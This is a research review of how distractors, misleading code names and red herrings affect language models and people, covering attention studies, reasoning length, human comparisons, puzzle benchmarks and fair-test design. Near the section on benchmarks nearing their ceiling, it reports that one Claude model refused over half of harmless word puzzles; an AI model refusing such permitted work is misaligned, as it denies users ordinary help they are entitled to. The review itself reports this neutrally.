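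The same copying can be useful. Llama-3.1-8B's likely continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When a sentence about the main language of Russia came before those words, the likely continuations included "Spanish". A fix that suppressed all influence from apparently irrelevant text would lose such benefits.

Niu and colleagues found different sets of heads for different kinds of fact, which would make a general remedy difficult. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched for heads in the same model using 19 kinds of fact and found considerable overlap. They measured how much the distractor weakened the model's preference for the right answer over the distracting one, then switched off 80 heads. Switching off heads selected from a mixture of all the kinds restored 146% of the lost preference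 on average, compared with 140% for heads selected separately for each kind.

A figure above 100% means that switching off the heads did more than undo the distraction, because the model then favoured the right answer more strongly than it had before the distractor was added. The average covers only the 1,722 of 2,280 test cases in which the model originally preferred the right answer and the distractor clearly weakened that preference.

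In models that accept images, a distractor can act by changing how the model represents the question. *Back to the Question* (2026) reports tests of Qwen2.5-VL on images with up to five distractors. Averaged across layers, the relevant part's share of the attention to the image fell from between 57% and 66% with one distractor to between 23% and 39% with five. The researchers then blocked specific connections in the middle layers. Of the answers that distractors had turned from right to wrong, the following shares became right again:

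| Connection blocked | Answers repaired |
|---|---|
| From the distractors to everything else | 56% |
| From the distractors to the text of the question | 47% |
| From the distractors directly to the point where the model answers | 3% |

The distractors thus did most of their repairable damage through the question's text. The percentages cover only answers that the distractors had spoiled, not any correct answers that the blocking itself spoiled. Strengthening attention to relevant text may also help. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) reports that increasing selected heads' attention to the relevant document reduced distraction.

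Lee and colleagues observed attention in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model without manipulating it. The model attended much more to the distractors when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. In a separate analysis, its uncertainty about the next token rose steadily as the number of hard negatives increased from zero to ten. Both findings are consistent with competition for attention, but a model that has already made a mistake for another reason might also return to the distractor and become less certain.

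### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model can notice that a sentence is irrelevant, but it can also find a use for it. Gema and colleagues studied this with 2,500 questions that need almost no reasoning and all have the answer 2. A typical question says that you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five distractors containing numbers, and then asks how many fruits you have. In a version about a cat and a dog, one distractor gives a 46% probability that the animals have certain weights.

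The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. They called the first controlled overthinking: the prompt set a token budget and told the model to use all of it, with phrases such as "think harder". OpenAI's models received a low, medium or high effort setting instead. In the second, natural overthinking, the prompt did not mention a budget. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers compared the shortest answers with the second shortest, and so on up to the longest.

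| Model | Budget set by the researchers | Length chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from near 100% to about 85–90% | Similar fall |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| o3 | Stable | Stable or slightly lower |

o3 may have been stable partly because its reasoning on this task was shorter. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, improved when the researchers gave them a reasoning budget, but without one, their longer answers were less accurate. In the reasoning the researchers read, models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors.

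The effect of longer reasoning depended on the kind of distractor. When the distractor was Python code, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% with a larger reasoning budget, while R1's hardly changed and o3's improved. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on the GSM-IC problems, which each contain one irrelevant sentence. The counting task was also well suited to showing harm, because Opus 4 scored close to 100% without reasoning and had almost no room to improve.

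Lee and colleagues collected five answers per question on NoisyBench, comparing clean items with the same items with hard negatives added. On clean items, longer answers were less accurate on the stereotype questions in BBQ and the logic puzzles in BBEH-Mini, but more accurate on the document questions in Musique and the customer-service tasks for a shop. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate for every benchmark and model they examined. They graph these trends but don't give exact figures.

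### Length as a cause or a symptom

Comparing five answers to the same question largely rules out question difficulty as the reason long answers are more often wrong, since every question contributes equally to the short and long groups. It doesn't rule out that errors cause the length. An attempt that goes wrong early may run long because the model reaches contradictions and keeps checking.

Setting a budget is a better test of cause, because the researchers decide which answers should be longer. By this test, the evidence that longer reasoning causes errors is fairly strong for Claude Opus 4 and weak for DeepSeek R1, whose accuracy fell sharply only when the researchers did not set the length. Even for Opus 4, the cause may be the instruction rather than the length, since a demand to use every token could suggest that an easy question is hard. However, the Claude models also did worse with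 larger budgets when the prompt said that they did not need to use all the tokens.

The two methods can give very different results on logic puzzles. Gema and colleagues tested nine models on 200 puzzles that involve working out, for example, who has which job and lives in which house. When the models chose the length, longer answers were less accurate for all nine. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, four of the models generally did better with more reasoning, and most of the others showed no clear trend. On these puzzles, a long answer is mainly a sign that the model is having difficulty. The shortest answers worked through the clues systematically, while the longest often included many trial arrangements and doubts about earlier deductions.

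Longer reasoning can also lead models to rely on the wrong learned associations. In another task, models predicted students' grades from details of their lives. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades. Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study time when it answered without reasoning, but as its reasoning budget grew, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which were plausible but weaker predictors. When the prompt included 16 example students with their grades, the model continued to rely on study time at every budget.

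Lee and colleagues found that models used more tokens in their reasoning and made more errors as the distractor became more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not produce longer answers, so prompt length alone does not explain the extra tokens. These results suggest that the model treats a similar passage as useful, uses tokens on it and then makes an error, but they do not show that cutting the reasoning short would have prevented the error.

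*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) cites earlier work in which shorter answers were more accurate on average and models sometimes abandoned a correct answer after checking it. It suggests that the number of such revisions, more than length, may be the main cause of the lower accuracy of longer answers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) notes that studies of long reasoning have not separated systematic errors from inconsistent ones. Wrong answers should tend to be the same across repeated attempts if longer reasoning makes a model use the distractor, and should vary if it only makes the model erratic.

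Comparisons of models with and without reasoning gave opposite results in the logic and image tests described earlier. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, reasoning made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters follow irrelevant instructions more often, but it helped some larger models with a different design. These 2026 studies did not test fruit counting, so they do not show whether the successors of Claude Opus 4 still fail at it.

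## Whether people are distracted less than models

People also use irrelevant numbers and trust misleading names, although critics often present these errors as ones a person would not make. The few experiments that gave people and models the same tasks have had mixed results.

### Irrelevant numbers in children's arithmetic

A well-known trick problem mentions a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asks how old the captain is. In *Word problems*, a review of what makes word problems difficult, Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015) report that 76 of 97 first and second graders calculated an answer from the two numbers. The animals are not distractors in the sense used here, because a distractor leaves the correct answer unchanged and this problem has no correct answer. But the result shows a habit that makes people vulnerable to distractors. Daroczy and colleagues explain that textbooks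 generally imply that every problem can be solved and every number matters. They also cite research in which irrelevant words or numbers led to more errors.

Irrelevant numbers do not always have this effect. Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, tested 444 Dutch pupils in grades three to six. In one problem, 684 contestants enter a cycling race, 248 drop out, and the question is how many finish. The altered version adds that the contestants came from 10 different countries. In every grade, pupils did about as well with the extra number as without it, although Hickendorff had expected it to cause errors, particularly among the younger pupils. Each pupil solved eight one-step problems of each kind, which gives up to 3,552 answers per kind, so a large drop in accuracy would very likely have shown up.

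The 10 in the cycling problem may be easy to dismiss because it counts countries and the question is about contestants. The number of contestants in another race might be harder to dismiss. In the Bangla problems described earlier, models made the most errors when the distractor gave the same kind of quantity for someone else.

Comparisons between people and models also depend on which people take part, because some are more distractible than others. *Inhibitory control and academic achievement*, a study of university students, cites earlier work on a memory test in which poor problem solvers recalled less of the critical information and more of what they should have ignored.

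Whether people are distracted less than models also depends on the problems, and researchers have seldom given pupils and models the same ones. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, notes that researchers in that field do not really know which types of word problem models can solve.

### Names that mislead programmers

Variable names can mislead programmers even when nobody chose them to mislead. Avidan and Feitelson showed programmers six real functions from software libraries, with either their original variable names or single letters. Feitelson (2021) recalls in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* that for three of the functions, the original names made no significant difference to how long people took. Several people made mistakes, all in versions with the original names. Avidan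 and Feitelson concluded that these names were worse than meaningless ones, although the developers presumably meant them to help.

In paired tests of models, researchers usually treat the original names as the helpful condition, but if some of those names are misleading, replacing them with neutral ones can remove false hints as well as true ones.

Feitelson also discusses an older experiment by Soloway and Ehrlich, in which programmers had to fill in a missing comparison sign. This is a simplified version in Python:

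```python
max = 1000000
for number in numbers:
    if number ___ max:
        max = number
```

The intended sign is `<`, because the code is meant to find the smallest number. The only clue is the large starting value, which would be a mistake in code that looks for a maximum. Feitelson objects that the name contradicts the rest of the code rather than just failing to describe the variable. A programmer who writes `>` makes a reasonable mistake by believing a prominent name over an inconspicuous number. The same objection applies to the completion task in Face/Off.

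### Three meanings of the claim

The claim that distractors affect people less than models could mean any of three things:

- People score higher than models when a distractor or misleading name is present.
- People's scores fall less than models' scores when a tester adds one.
- People and models fail on different items.

The group that loses less accuracy to distractors can still have the lower score. In an invented example, a model falls from 95% to 80% when distractors are added, and a group of people falls from 60% to 55%. The model loses three times as many points but still scores much higher. Two groups could also lose 10 points each on entirely different problems.

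### Fifty students and seven models

The closest comparison of people and models on misleading names began with a study of people. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), Nguyen, Le and colleagues gave 50 computer science undergraduates short functions and asked for the exact output for a particular input. The ten JavaScript and ten Python functions were each originally under 15 lines long. The students had pencil and paper and 75 minutes for 12 questions, and they could not run the code.

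Each function had five versions. One kept the original variable names, one had neutral names, and one had misleading names taken from other programs. The other two had a scrambled order of execution, and one of these also had neutral names. No student saw two versions of the same function.

In June 2026, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* reported how seven language models performed on the same functions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the three versions that differ only in their names, and the drops in percentage points.

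| | Original | Neutral | Misleading | Drop, original to misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 12.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 | 3.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 12.4 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | −4.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
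| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 outscored the students on all three versions, even though its score fell 12 points with misleading names. SmolLM3 did slightly better than the students with the original names and slightly worse with the misleading ones. The other five models scored below 16% on the original code, so their drops may be small only because their scores had little room to fall.

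The two stronger models lost more points than the students, which fits the usual claim, but the students' drop is very uncertain. The students gave 53 correct answers out of 131 with the original names and 46 out of 121 with the misleading ones. Assuming the answers are independent, the 95% interval for the students' drop runs from a gain of 9.6 points to a loss of 14.5, which includes the drops of both stronger models.

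The students' average also combines very different results for the two programming languages. Each cell below gives the percentage correct with original, neutral and misleading names, in that order.

| | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 43 → 21 → 26 | 38 → 53 → 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58 → 58 → 38 | 70 → 70 → 65 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 40 → 45 → 26 | 50 → 43 → 42 |

In JavaScript, misleading names lowered the students' scores by 17 points, compared with about 20 for DeepSeek-R1 and 13 for SmolLM3. In Python, the students scored 12.5 points higher with misleading names, while DeepSeek-R1 scored about 5 points lower and SmolLM3 about 8 points lower. People therefore appear to resist misleading names only because of the results on the Python questions.

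Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged wrong assumptions and that removing them made students read the code more carefully. That would agree with Avidan and Feitelson's result. But correct answers rose from 24 out of 64 to 30 out of 60, which could easily be chance.

On the JavaScript functions, students did worse once neutral names replaced the original ones, whereas DeepSeek-R1 did worse only when the names were misleading. The students may have relied on the accurate hints in the original names, while the model may have followed the false hints in the misleading ones. This explanation is tentative because there were only 47 student answers to the functions with neutral names.

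Nguyen and colleagues also changed the "original" code by replacing the function's name with a placeholder, `myFunct`. They did this in every version except the one with misleading names, which had a false function name instead. Code that kept its true function name might have been easier, and the drop from that to the misleading version might have been larger.

### The experts' rise

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* reports that the most experienced students, whom it calls experts, were more accurate with misleading names (55.6%) than with the original ones (40.5%). Accuracy fell from 34.2% to 26.3% among beginners and from 45.1% to 37.5% in the intermediate group. The paper takes the experts' improvement as a sign that they rely on a program's structure more than on its names, and notes that no model showed the same pattern.

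The published percentages are consistent with the experts giving 17 correct answers out of 42 with the original names and 15 out of 27 with the misleading ones. At their original success rate, about 11 of the 27 answers would have been correct, so the rise depends on roughly four answers. The experts were also undergraduates, apparently those who reported at least a year's experience with the relevant programming language, so the result provides very little evidence about professional programmers.

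### Time, prompts and the choice of models

Accuracy does not measure the extra effort that altered code requires. Students spent an average of 140 seconds on a question with the original code and about a minute longer on the altered versions. With misleading names, correct answers tended to take longer than wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues infer that quick readers trusted the names, while slower ones traced what the code did. The extra time may be one reason the students' accuracy fell so little.

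On a separate set of 50 programs, the models' correct answers averaged 911 tokens of reasoning with the original names and 962 with the misleading ones, an increase of only 6%. Seconds and tokens are not directly comparable, but the students seem to have slowed down much more than the models.

The models' scores are also averages over 21 different prompts, some of which limited the length of the answer or added distracting code. The scores varied greatly with the prompt. With the basic prompt, SmolLM3 scored 25% with both original and misleading names. With a prompt that included a solved example and asked the model to trace the code line by line, it scored 55% with original names and 25% with misleading ones. On the original code, the same change of prompt raised Phi-4-mini's score from 0% to 65%, so its average of 6% is a poor measure of what it can do. Each of these single-prompt scores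 is based on 20 functions, so one answer changes it by 5 percentage points.

None of the seven models was a leading model, and the largest had 8 billion parameters. The reasoning models in CodeCrash made almost no errors on similar unaltered programs, so a leading model of 2026 would probably outscore these students by a wide margin. But the comparison cannot show whether misleading names would lower its score by more or less than they lower people's scores.

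### Combinatorics problems with added information

In a 2024 comparison, *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?*, Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel tested irrelevant information more directly. They wrote five versions of each of 25 problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. In one problem, the task is to count the ways three girls can divide nine pearls they have found. The version with a distractor adds that the girls are professional divers who can hold their breath for 8 to 10 minutes. Another version retells the problem as a story about pirates and gold bars.

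The participants were 35 Ukrainian school pupils and undergraduates aged 13 to 18, all with experience of mathematics competitions. The researchers divided them into five groups of seven and gave each group a different version of each of the 25 problems. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the four models tested, answered every version five times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Version | People | GPT-4 |
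|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | 78 | 82 |
| Irrelevant information added | 64 | 77 |
| Retold as a story | 74 | 70 |
| Larger numbers | 70 | 67 |
| Formal mathematical wording | 63 | 94 |

Irrelevant information lowered people's scores by 14 points and GPT-4's by 5. The story version lowered GPT-4's score more, by 12 points compared with 4 for people. Some stories contained irrelevant numbers, but the stories also changed the whole wording of the problem, so this version does not isolate the effect of a distractor.

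Nikolaiev and colleagues conclude that changes to the text affect GPT-4 but not people, based on which differences were statistically significant. All of GPT-4's significant differences were between the formal mathematical wording, on which it did exceptionally well, and another version. Neither GPT-4's 5-point drop nor people's 14-point drop was significant. The lack of significance is not good evidence that people were unaffected, especially since their drop was nearly three times GPT-4's.

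The human scores include only the best five participants in each group of seven. Leaving out the weakest two raises the scores and may hide some of the effect of distractors. The usual versions of the problems came from textbooks and websites that GPT-4 may have seen in training, which would give it an advantage on those versions. The participants also read the problems in Ukrainian, while GPT-4 read them in English.

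Two comparisons from earlier sections also gave mixed results. The added sentences in Jia and Liang's reading test lowered people's scores far less than those of the computer systems of 2017, but the disguised spelling in LingOly-TOO, which adds no distractor, lowered the scores of people and reasoning models about equally.

### Whether people and models fail on the same items

In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, the reasoning models tended to make more mistakes on the code where the students also made more mistakes. The paper measures this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between the students' accuracy and a model's was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four reasoning models, and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the other three.

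The agreement may be closer than it appears from these figures. The students gave only 600 answers to 100 items (twenty functions in five versions), or about six per item, and such rough estimates of difficulty tend to weaken a correlation. Phi-4-mini had the highest correlation but almost the lowest accuracy, so a model and the students can fail on similar items and still have very different scores.

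A correlation in difficulty does not show that the same names mislead both people and models, because a complicated function is hard for everyone whatever its names are. A better test would compare how much the misleading names lowered accuracy on each function for people and for models, but six answers per item are too few for that.

The students' wrong answers about one function suggest that names were not the main problem. The function adds the three previous numbers in a sequence to get the next one, and it returns 927 for the input 14. The version with misleading names calls it `smoothArea`. Only one of the twelve answers across the original and misleading versions was correct. Most of the wrong answers were close to the input, such as 12 or 15, or small numbers such as 3 and 5. The students seem to have guessed when the calculation became too long.

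On some of the combinatorics problems, every participant was right and GPT-4 was wrong in every attempt. In one story, a knight travels from Greenfields to Ponyville by one of three roads, then to Saddleford by one of five. He also chooses one of seven horses in Ponyville. The question is how many ways there are to travel between the towns, and the intended answer is 3 × 5 = 15. GPT-4 answered 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 and was wrong in all five attempts. All five participants gave the intended answer, although a strict reader might count riding a different horse as a different way to travel.

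But GPT-4 did better than people on the formal version of the pearl problem, which asks how many distinct sets are possible when drawing nine times from an urn of three numbered balls, replacing the ball each time. The order of the draws does not matter, so the correct answer is 55. GPT-4 was right all five times, and all five participants were wrong. Nikolaiev and colleagues report that the participants answered 3⁹, or 19,683, which counts different orders separately. The problem contains no distractor, so the result shows a difference in how people and GPT-4 read mathematical language, not in how easily irrelevant information misleads them.

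Brain recordings provide limited evidence that the same pieces of code confuse people and models. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) compares a model's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected text is to the model, with electrical brain signals recorded while programmers read the same code. Where the code was confusing, higher perplexity went with a stronger brain response associated with confusion. These signals reflect difficulty during reading, and a reader who is briefly confused may still give the right answer.

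People and models can also fail on the same item in different ways. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) describes a test of memory for digit sequences, without distractors. When models that answered from a prompt made a mistake, their answer still had the right number of digits 87% of the time, compared with 55% for people. The models typically repeated the whole sequence with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people rarely did.

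## Adding red herrings on purpose, and keeping the test fair

In 2023 and 2024, people did far better than language models on word-grouping puzzles, which contain red herrings by design. By early 2025 the best models had overtaken the average player, and the designer of one benchmark then added more red herrings to make the puzzles hard for models again. Making a test harder this way is easy, but it is fair only if the added material leaves the answer unchanged.

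### How the puzzles mislead

In a word-grouping puzzle, the solver sorts words into groups that each share a connection. In one invented example, the words bass, carp, heel, lace, perch, pike, sole and tongue form two groups of four. Five of the words are fish and only four are parts of a shoe, with sole being both, so sole has to go with the shoe parts. A solver who starts with the fish may put it in the wrong group.

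In the British quiz show *Only Connect*, contestants sort a wall of 16 words into four groups of four, with only one correct solution. On one wall, Churchill, Marx and Castro seem to belong to a group of historical figures, but Castro belongs with Canal Street, Chelsea and Darlinghurst in a group of gay villages. Puzzle-setters call such words red herrings. Unlike the distractors discussed so far, red herrings are part of the solution, so a tester can't delete them to get a clean version of the same puzzle.

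### The Only Connect Wall study

Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, collected 618 walls from 15 seasons of the show and tested models on 494 of them. They were interested in fixation, which happens when a wrong answer that comes to mind blocks the right one. Psychologists study it with problems such as finding one word that connects tennis, same and head (the answer is match). People do worse on these problems if they see wrong answers beforehand.

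The contestants on the show had solved 285 of the 494 walls, or 58%. GPT-4 solved at most seven, and GPT-3.5 at most two. To see how much of the models' poor results was due to red herrings, the researchers made two easier sets of puzzles. They made the first set by swapping groups at random between walls, so that most groups no longer appeared beside words chosen to conflict with them. They built the second set from WordNet, a database of English words and their categories, to avoid red herrings altogether. The table gives the number of walls solved out of 494.

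| Puzzles | GPT-4, no solved examples | GPT-4, five solved examples | Contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original walls | 6 | 7 | 285 |
| Groups swapped between walls | 59 | 68 | – |
| New walls from WordNet | 471 | 298 | – |

The swapped walls are the better control, because they require the same knowledge as the originals. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4 found 655 of the 1,976 groups on the swapped walls and 269 on the originals, so the red herrings clearly hurt its performance. But GPT-4 still failed on 86% of the swapped walls, so the red herrings were not its only difficulty. Many groups require knowledge of British culture, such as the names of professional snooker players or female radio presenters. The model also made errors unrelated to the connections, such as including words that were not on the wall.

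The WordNet walls are weaker evidence about the effect of red herrings, because they also replace obscure trivia with dictionary categories. Oddly, giving GPT-4 solved examples lowered its score on these walls from 471 to 298. Alavi Naeini and colleagues did not test people on either easier set, so the study does not show whether red herrings harm GPT-4's performance more than people's.

### Connections, from a human lead to a model lead

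The *New York Times* publishes a similar daily puzzle called Connections, also with 16 words in four groups. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Finds NYT Connections Game Defeats Best AI Models* (2024) describes a test on more than 400 of these puzzles. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully solved only 18%. Novice and expert players both did better, although in an early version of the study the novices were only marginally ahead of GPT-4o. The models did relatively well on groups of words related in meaning, but had more trouble with multiword expressions and with groups that combined a word's form with its meaning. This again suggests that red herrings were only part of the problem.

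*nyt-connections* (Mazur, 2025) is a benchmark that tracks models' scores on these puzzles over time. GPT-4 Turbo led the first results with a score of 31.0 on 267 puzzles. By early 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 90.7 on a set of 436. These scores include partial credit for incomplete solutions, so they are not directly comparable with the 18% of puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully solved. The models also had only one attempt per puzzle, whereas players on the newspaper's site can make several mistakes and see a message when a guess is one word away from a correct group.

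For a fairer comparison with people, Mazur simulated the game with these messages and a limit on mistakes. Under these rules, o1 won 98.9% of its games. According to the newspaper's figures, players solved about 71% of the puzzles on average from December 2024 to February 2025, with daily rates between 39% and 98%. These players had chosen to play, so they were probably better than the general public. o1 did much better than the average player, but the best players won every game.

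### Four extra words

Mazur released Extended NYT Connections in February 2025 because scores on the ordinary version were nearing the maximum. The extended version adds as many as four trick words that fit none of the puzzle's four categories. The solver must find the same four groups and leave the trick words out. Unlike *sole* in the invented example, these words are distractors, because removing them doesn't change the correct groups.

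The trick words make the puzzles harder because they can lead the solver to a wrong group and because they prevent the solver from finding the last group by elimination. In an ordinary puzzle, the four words left after three correct groups must form the fourth. With four trick words added, eight words remain, and there are 70 ways to choose four of them. Mazur gave the loss of elimination as a reason for the change, since solvers needed to know only three of the categories under the original rules.

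The next table compares scores on the two versions as of April 2025.

| Model | Ordinary puzzles | With trick words | Difference (points) | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 90.7 | 70.8 | 19.9 | 22% |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 53.6 | 18.8 | 26% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.4 | 38.6 | 15.8 | 29% |
| o1-mini | 42.2 | 27.0 | 15.2 | 36% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 27.9 | 18.7 | 9.2 | 33% |
| Phi-4 | 11.6 | 10.2 | 1.4 | 12% |

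The differences are not true drops, because the extended set had grown to 651 puzzles and the added ones may have been harder or easier. Even on identical puzzles, the comparison would combine two effects, because the extra words both tempt solvers and stop them from using elimination. A third version could separate these effects by adding four words with no plausible link to any group. In the invented puzzle, *piano* would prevent elimination without tempting anyone, while *whale* might tempt a solver looking for fish.

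In April 2025, o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computation, led with 82.5. It probably hadn't just memorised the solutions, because it scored 81.5 on the newest 100 puzzles. Those puzzles may also have been harder than average. Tom's Guide's *The 10 toughest NYT Connections of 2025* (2025) counts 19 puzzles from January to May of that year that a panel of testers rated at least 4 out of 5 for difficulty, and none after May.

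### Near the ceiling again

In April 2025, the trick words may have lowered o1's score by close to 20 points. By December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 96.8 out of 100 on the extended version, so the trick words could not have lowered its score by more than 3.2 points on average.

Later results are similar, with one exception that has little to do with red herrings. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 2* quotes Mazur's results for two Claude models from 2026. Opus 4.6 scored 94.7%, but Opus 4.7 refused to answer more than half of the puzzles and scored 90.9% on the rest. If refusals count as zero, its overall score would be below 46%. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the newer model was far more easily misled, when the low score is mostly due to refusals. The 3.8-point difference on answered puzzles is also hard to interpret, because the puzzles that Opus 4.7 answered may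 not have been typical.

The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) for 20 June has a separate Connections table for older models, in which GLM-5.2 had just taken the lead with 92.7, ahead of another model at 92.5. With older models scoring this high, the benchmark has little room left to rank the newest ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI progress as outpacing evaluations in general.

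### Other ways to harden a benchmark

BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which Google researchers released in 2025, replaces the tasks of an earlier reasoning benchmark with harder ones, some of which contain distractors. In one task, the solver has to count objects of a certain kind in a long list that includes many other kinds. The benchmark raises difficulty in several ways at once, so a low score does not show how much the distractors hurt performance. NoisyBench measures this more directly by adding distractors to a small version of the same benchmark, where hard negatives halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's score.

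MMLU-Pro makes a multiple-choice test harder by raising the number of options from four to as many as ten. These extra wrong options would lower scores even if none of them were tempting, because guessing becomes less successful. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among n options on the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k) / n.

A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random would score 70% with four options and 64% with ten. One that knows 20% would fall from 40% to 28%. Only a larger fall could show that models were drawn to the new options. MMLU-Pro's questions also differ from those of the original test, so subtracting one published score from the other does not measure the effect of extra options. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, now lists MMLU-Pro among its legacy evaluations in *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

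A third method is to change a famous riddle so that its usual answer no longer applies. *MisguidedAttention*, by cpldcpu, collects altered versions of riddles such as the trolley problem, the Monty Hall problem and river-crossing puzzles. Models often solve the original riddle instead, or produce a long and irrelevant chain of reasoning. In an invented example, a farmer wants to cross a river with a goat, in a boat that holds them both. The answer is one crossing, but a model may add the wolf and cabbage from the original riddle and describe seven crossings.

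These riddles test recall more than resistance to distractors. Altering a riddle changes its correct answer, so the original can't serve as the version without the distractor, and a model may answer the original from memory. A better comparison would be an equally simple question with no famous counterpart, such as how many crossings a nurse needs to take one suitcase over the river. If a model answers that correctly but fails with the farmer and the goat, the familiar wording is probably the cause.

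### When using an irrelevant clause is sensible

People normally expect what they are told to be relevant. The philosopher Paul Grice included this expectation in his 1975 account of conversation, in which listeners assume that a speaker is cooperative and look for an interpretation that gives each remark a point. A critic of distractor tests can therefore argue that a model using an added clause has understood the text as a cooperative reader would, and that the tester has broken the rules of communication.

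Defenders of the tests can reply that a detail may be relevant to a conversation without being relevant to a calculation. People often mention details for colour or context, and a competent reader does not put every number into a sum. Even a reader who expects every detail to be relevant still has to find an interpretation that the words support.

Both arguments are easier to judge on a specific problem. Suppose that a baker makes 60 rolls and sells 45, and the question is how many are left. The answer is 15. A tester could add either of two sentences:

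- Six of the rolls were burnt.
- The week before, she made six fewer rolls.

With the first sentence, a model might assume that the baker threw the burnt rolls away and answer 9. The text does not say that she did, but bakers often do, and it would explain why the speaker mentioned them. The critic is right about this item, because marking 9 as wrong would penalise a reasonable guess.

With the second sentence, a model might also answer 9, by subtracting the 45 sales from last week's 54 rolls or by subtracting an extra 6 from this week's. No reasonable interpretation supports either calculation, because the question is about this week's rolls and the text gives their exact number. The defender is therefore right about the second sentence, even though it can lead to the same wrong answer as the first.

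The tester can fix the ambiguous item without making it less tempting. If the question asks how many of the rolls the baker did not sell, the answer is 15 whether she kept the burnt ones or threw them away, so a model that subtracts the 6 is wrong. The same approach might have fixed some of the doubtful items in the retest of the kiwi problems.

Another way to test the objection is to tell the model that some of the information may be irrelevant. If the expectation of relevance caused the errors, this warning should remove most of them. With a similar instruction, Codex recovered only about a quarter of the performance it had lost to irrelevant sentences. This is fairly weak evidence against the objection as a complete explanation, because Codex was an early model that may not have followed instructions well.

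The strength of the objection also depends on where the added text comes from. It is strongest for short school problems, where a single author seems to have chosen every sentence. It is much weaker for search results and old chat messages, because the user did not choose each line as part of the question. It hardly applies to Connections, where misleading the solver is a recognised part of the game.

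### Checking generated distractors

Testers increasingly have language models write their distractors, because a test may need thousands of them. They must then check that each distractor leaves the correct answer unchanged. A program can do this for code, formal logic and problems generated from a graph.

No such proof is possible for ordinary prose, so testers rely on human reviewers, another language model, or both. The reviewer should solve the altered problem without seeing the intended answer, because a reviewer who already knows the answer is likely to read the text in the way that supports it. Testers should then ask the reviewer whether any reasonable interpretation would lead to a different answer.

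Even a fairly good check leaves some flawed items. Suppose a model writes 1,000 distractors, and 200 of them change the correct answer. Reviewers catch 160 of those and also reject 80 good ones by mistake. Of the 760 items that pass, 40 are flawed, or 5.3%. If the tested model answers those 40 correctly according to the new text, they will all be scored wrong against the answer key. That alone could produce a measured drop of about 5 points.

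Selecting the most effective distractors increases the share of flawed items in a test. Suppose a tester starts with 40 flawed items and 720 good ones, and keeps only those that a trial model gets wrong. If the model gets 90% of the flawed items wrong but only 10% of the good ones, the final test has 36 flawed items and 72 good ones, so a third of it is flawed. Testers who choose distractors this way need to check them again afterwards.

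Whoever adds trick words to a grouping puzzle has to check the whole solution as well as each word. In the invented puzzle, *eel* would be a bad addition because it is a fish, and *buckle* because some shoes have one. Mazur reports double-checking that no trick word fits a category in its puzzle. But four trick words could each pass that check and still form a new group. Whale, seal, dolphin and otter are neither fish nor parts of a shoe, but a solver could fairly group them as mammals that live in or near water.

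### A procedure for a fair test

The following steps apply to both distractors and misleading names.

1. **Start with clean items that have one clear answer.** The tested models should solve many of them but not nearly all, to avoid floor and ceiling effects. If the source is public, some newly written items help to show whether memorised answers affect the result.

2. **Make the change and confirm that the answer is the same.** A program should do this where possible, and otherwise at least two reviewers should work independently. An added number should not equal the correct answer, as it did in one GSM-IC problem.

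3. **Have people solve the items.** Different people should receive the clean and altered versions, so that nobody remembers the answer. Several solvers are necessary to detect ambiguity. If 30% of readers would interpret an item differently, three solvers would all give the intended answer 34% of the time. With ten solvers, this would happen only 3% of the time. When people disagree, the tester should read their explanations, because a wrong answer can come from ambiguity or from an ordinary mistake.

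4. **Add neutral controls.** For a distractor, this means filler of the same length in the same position, with no plausible connection to the question. For misleading names, it means a version with neutral names. These controls show how much of the drop comes from extra length or from losing helpful names.

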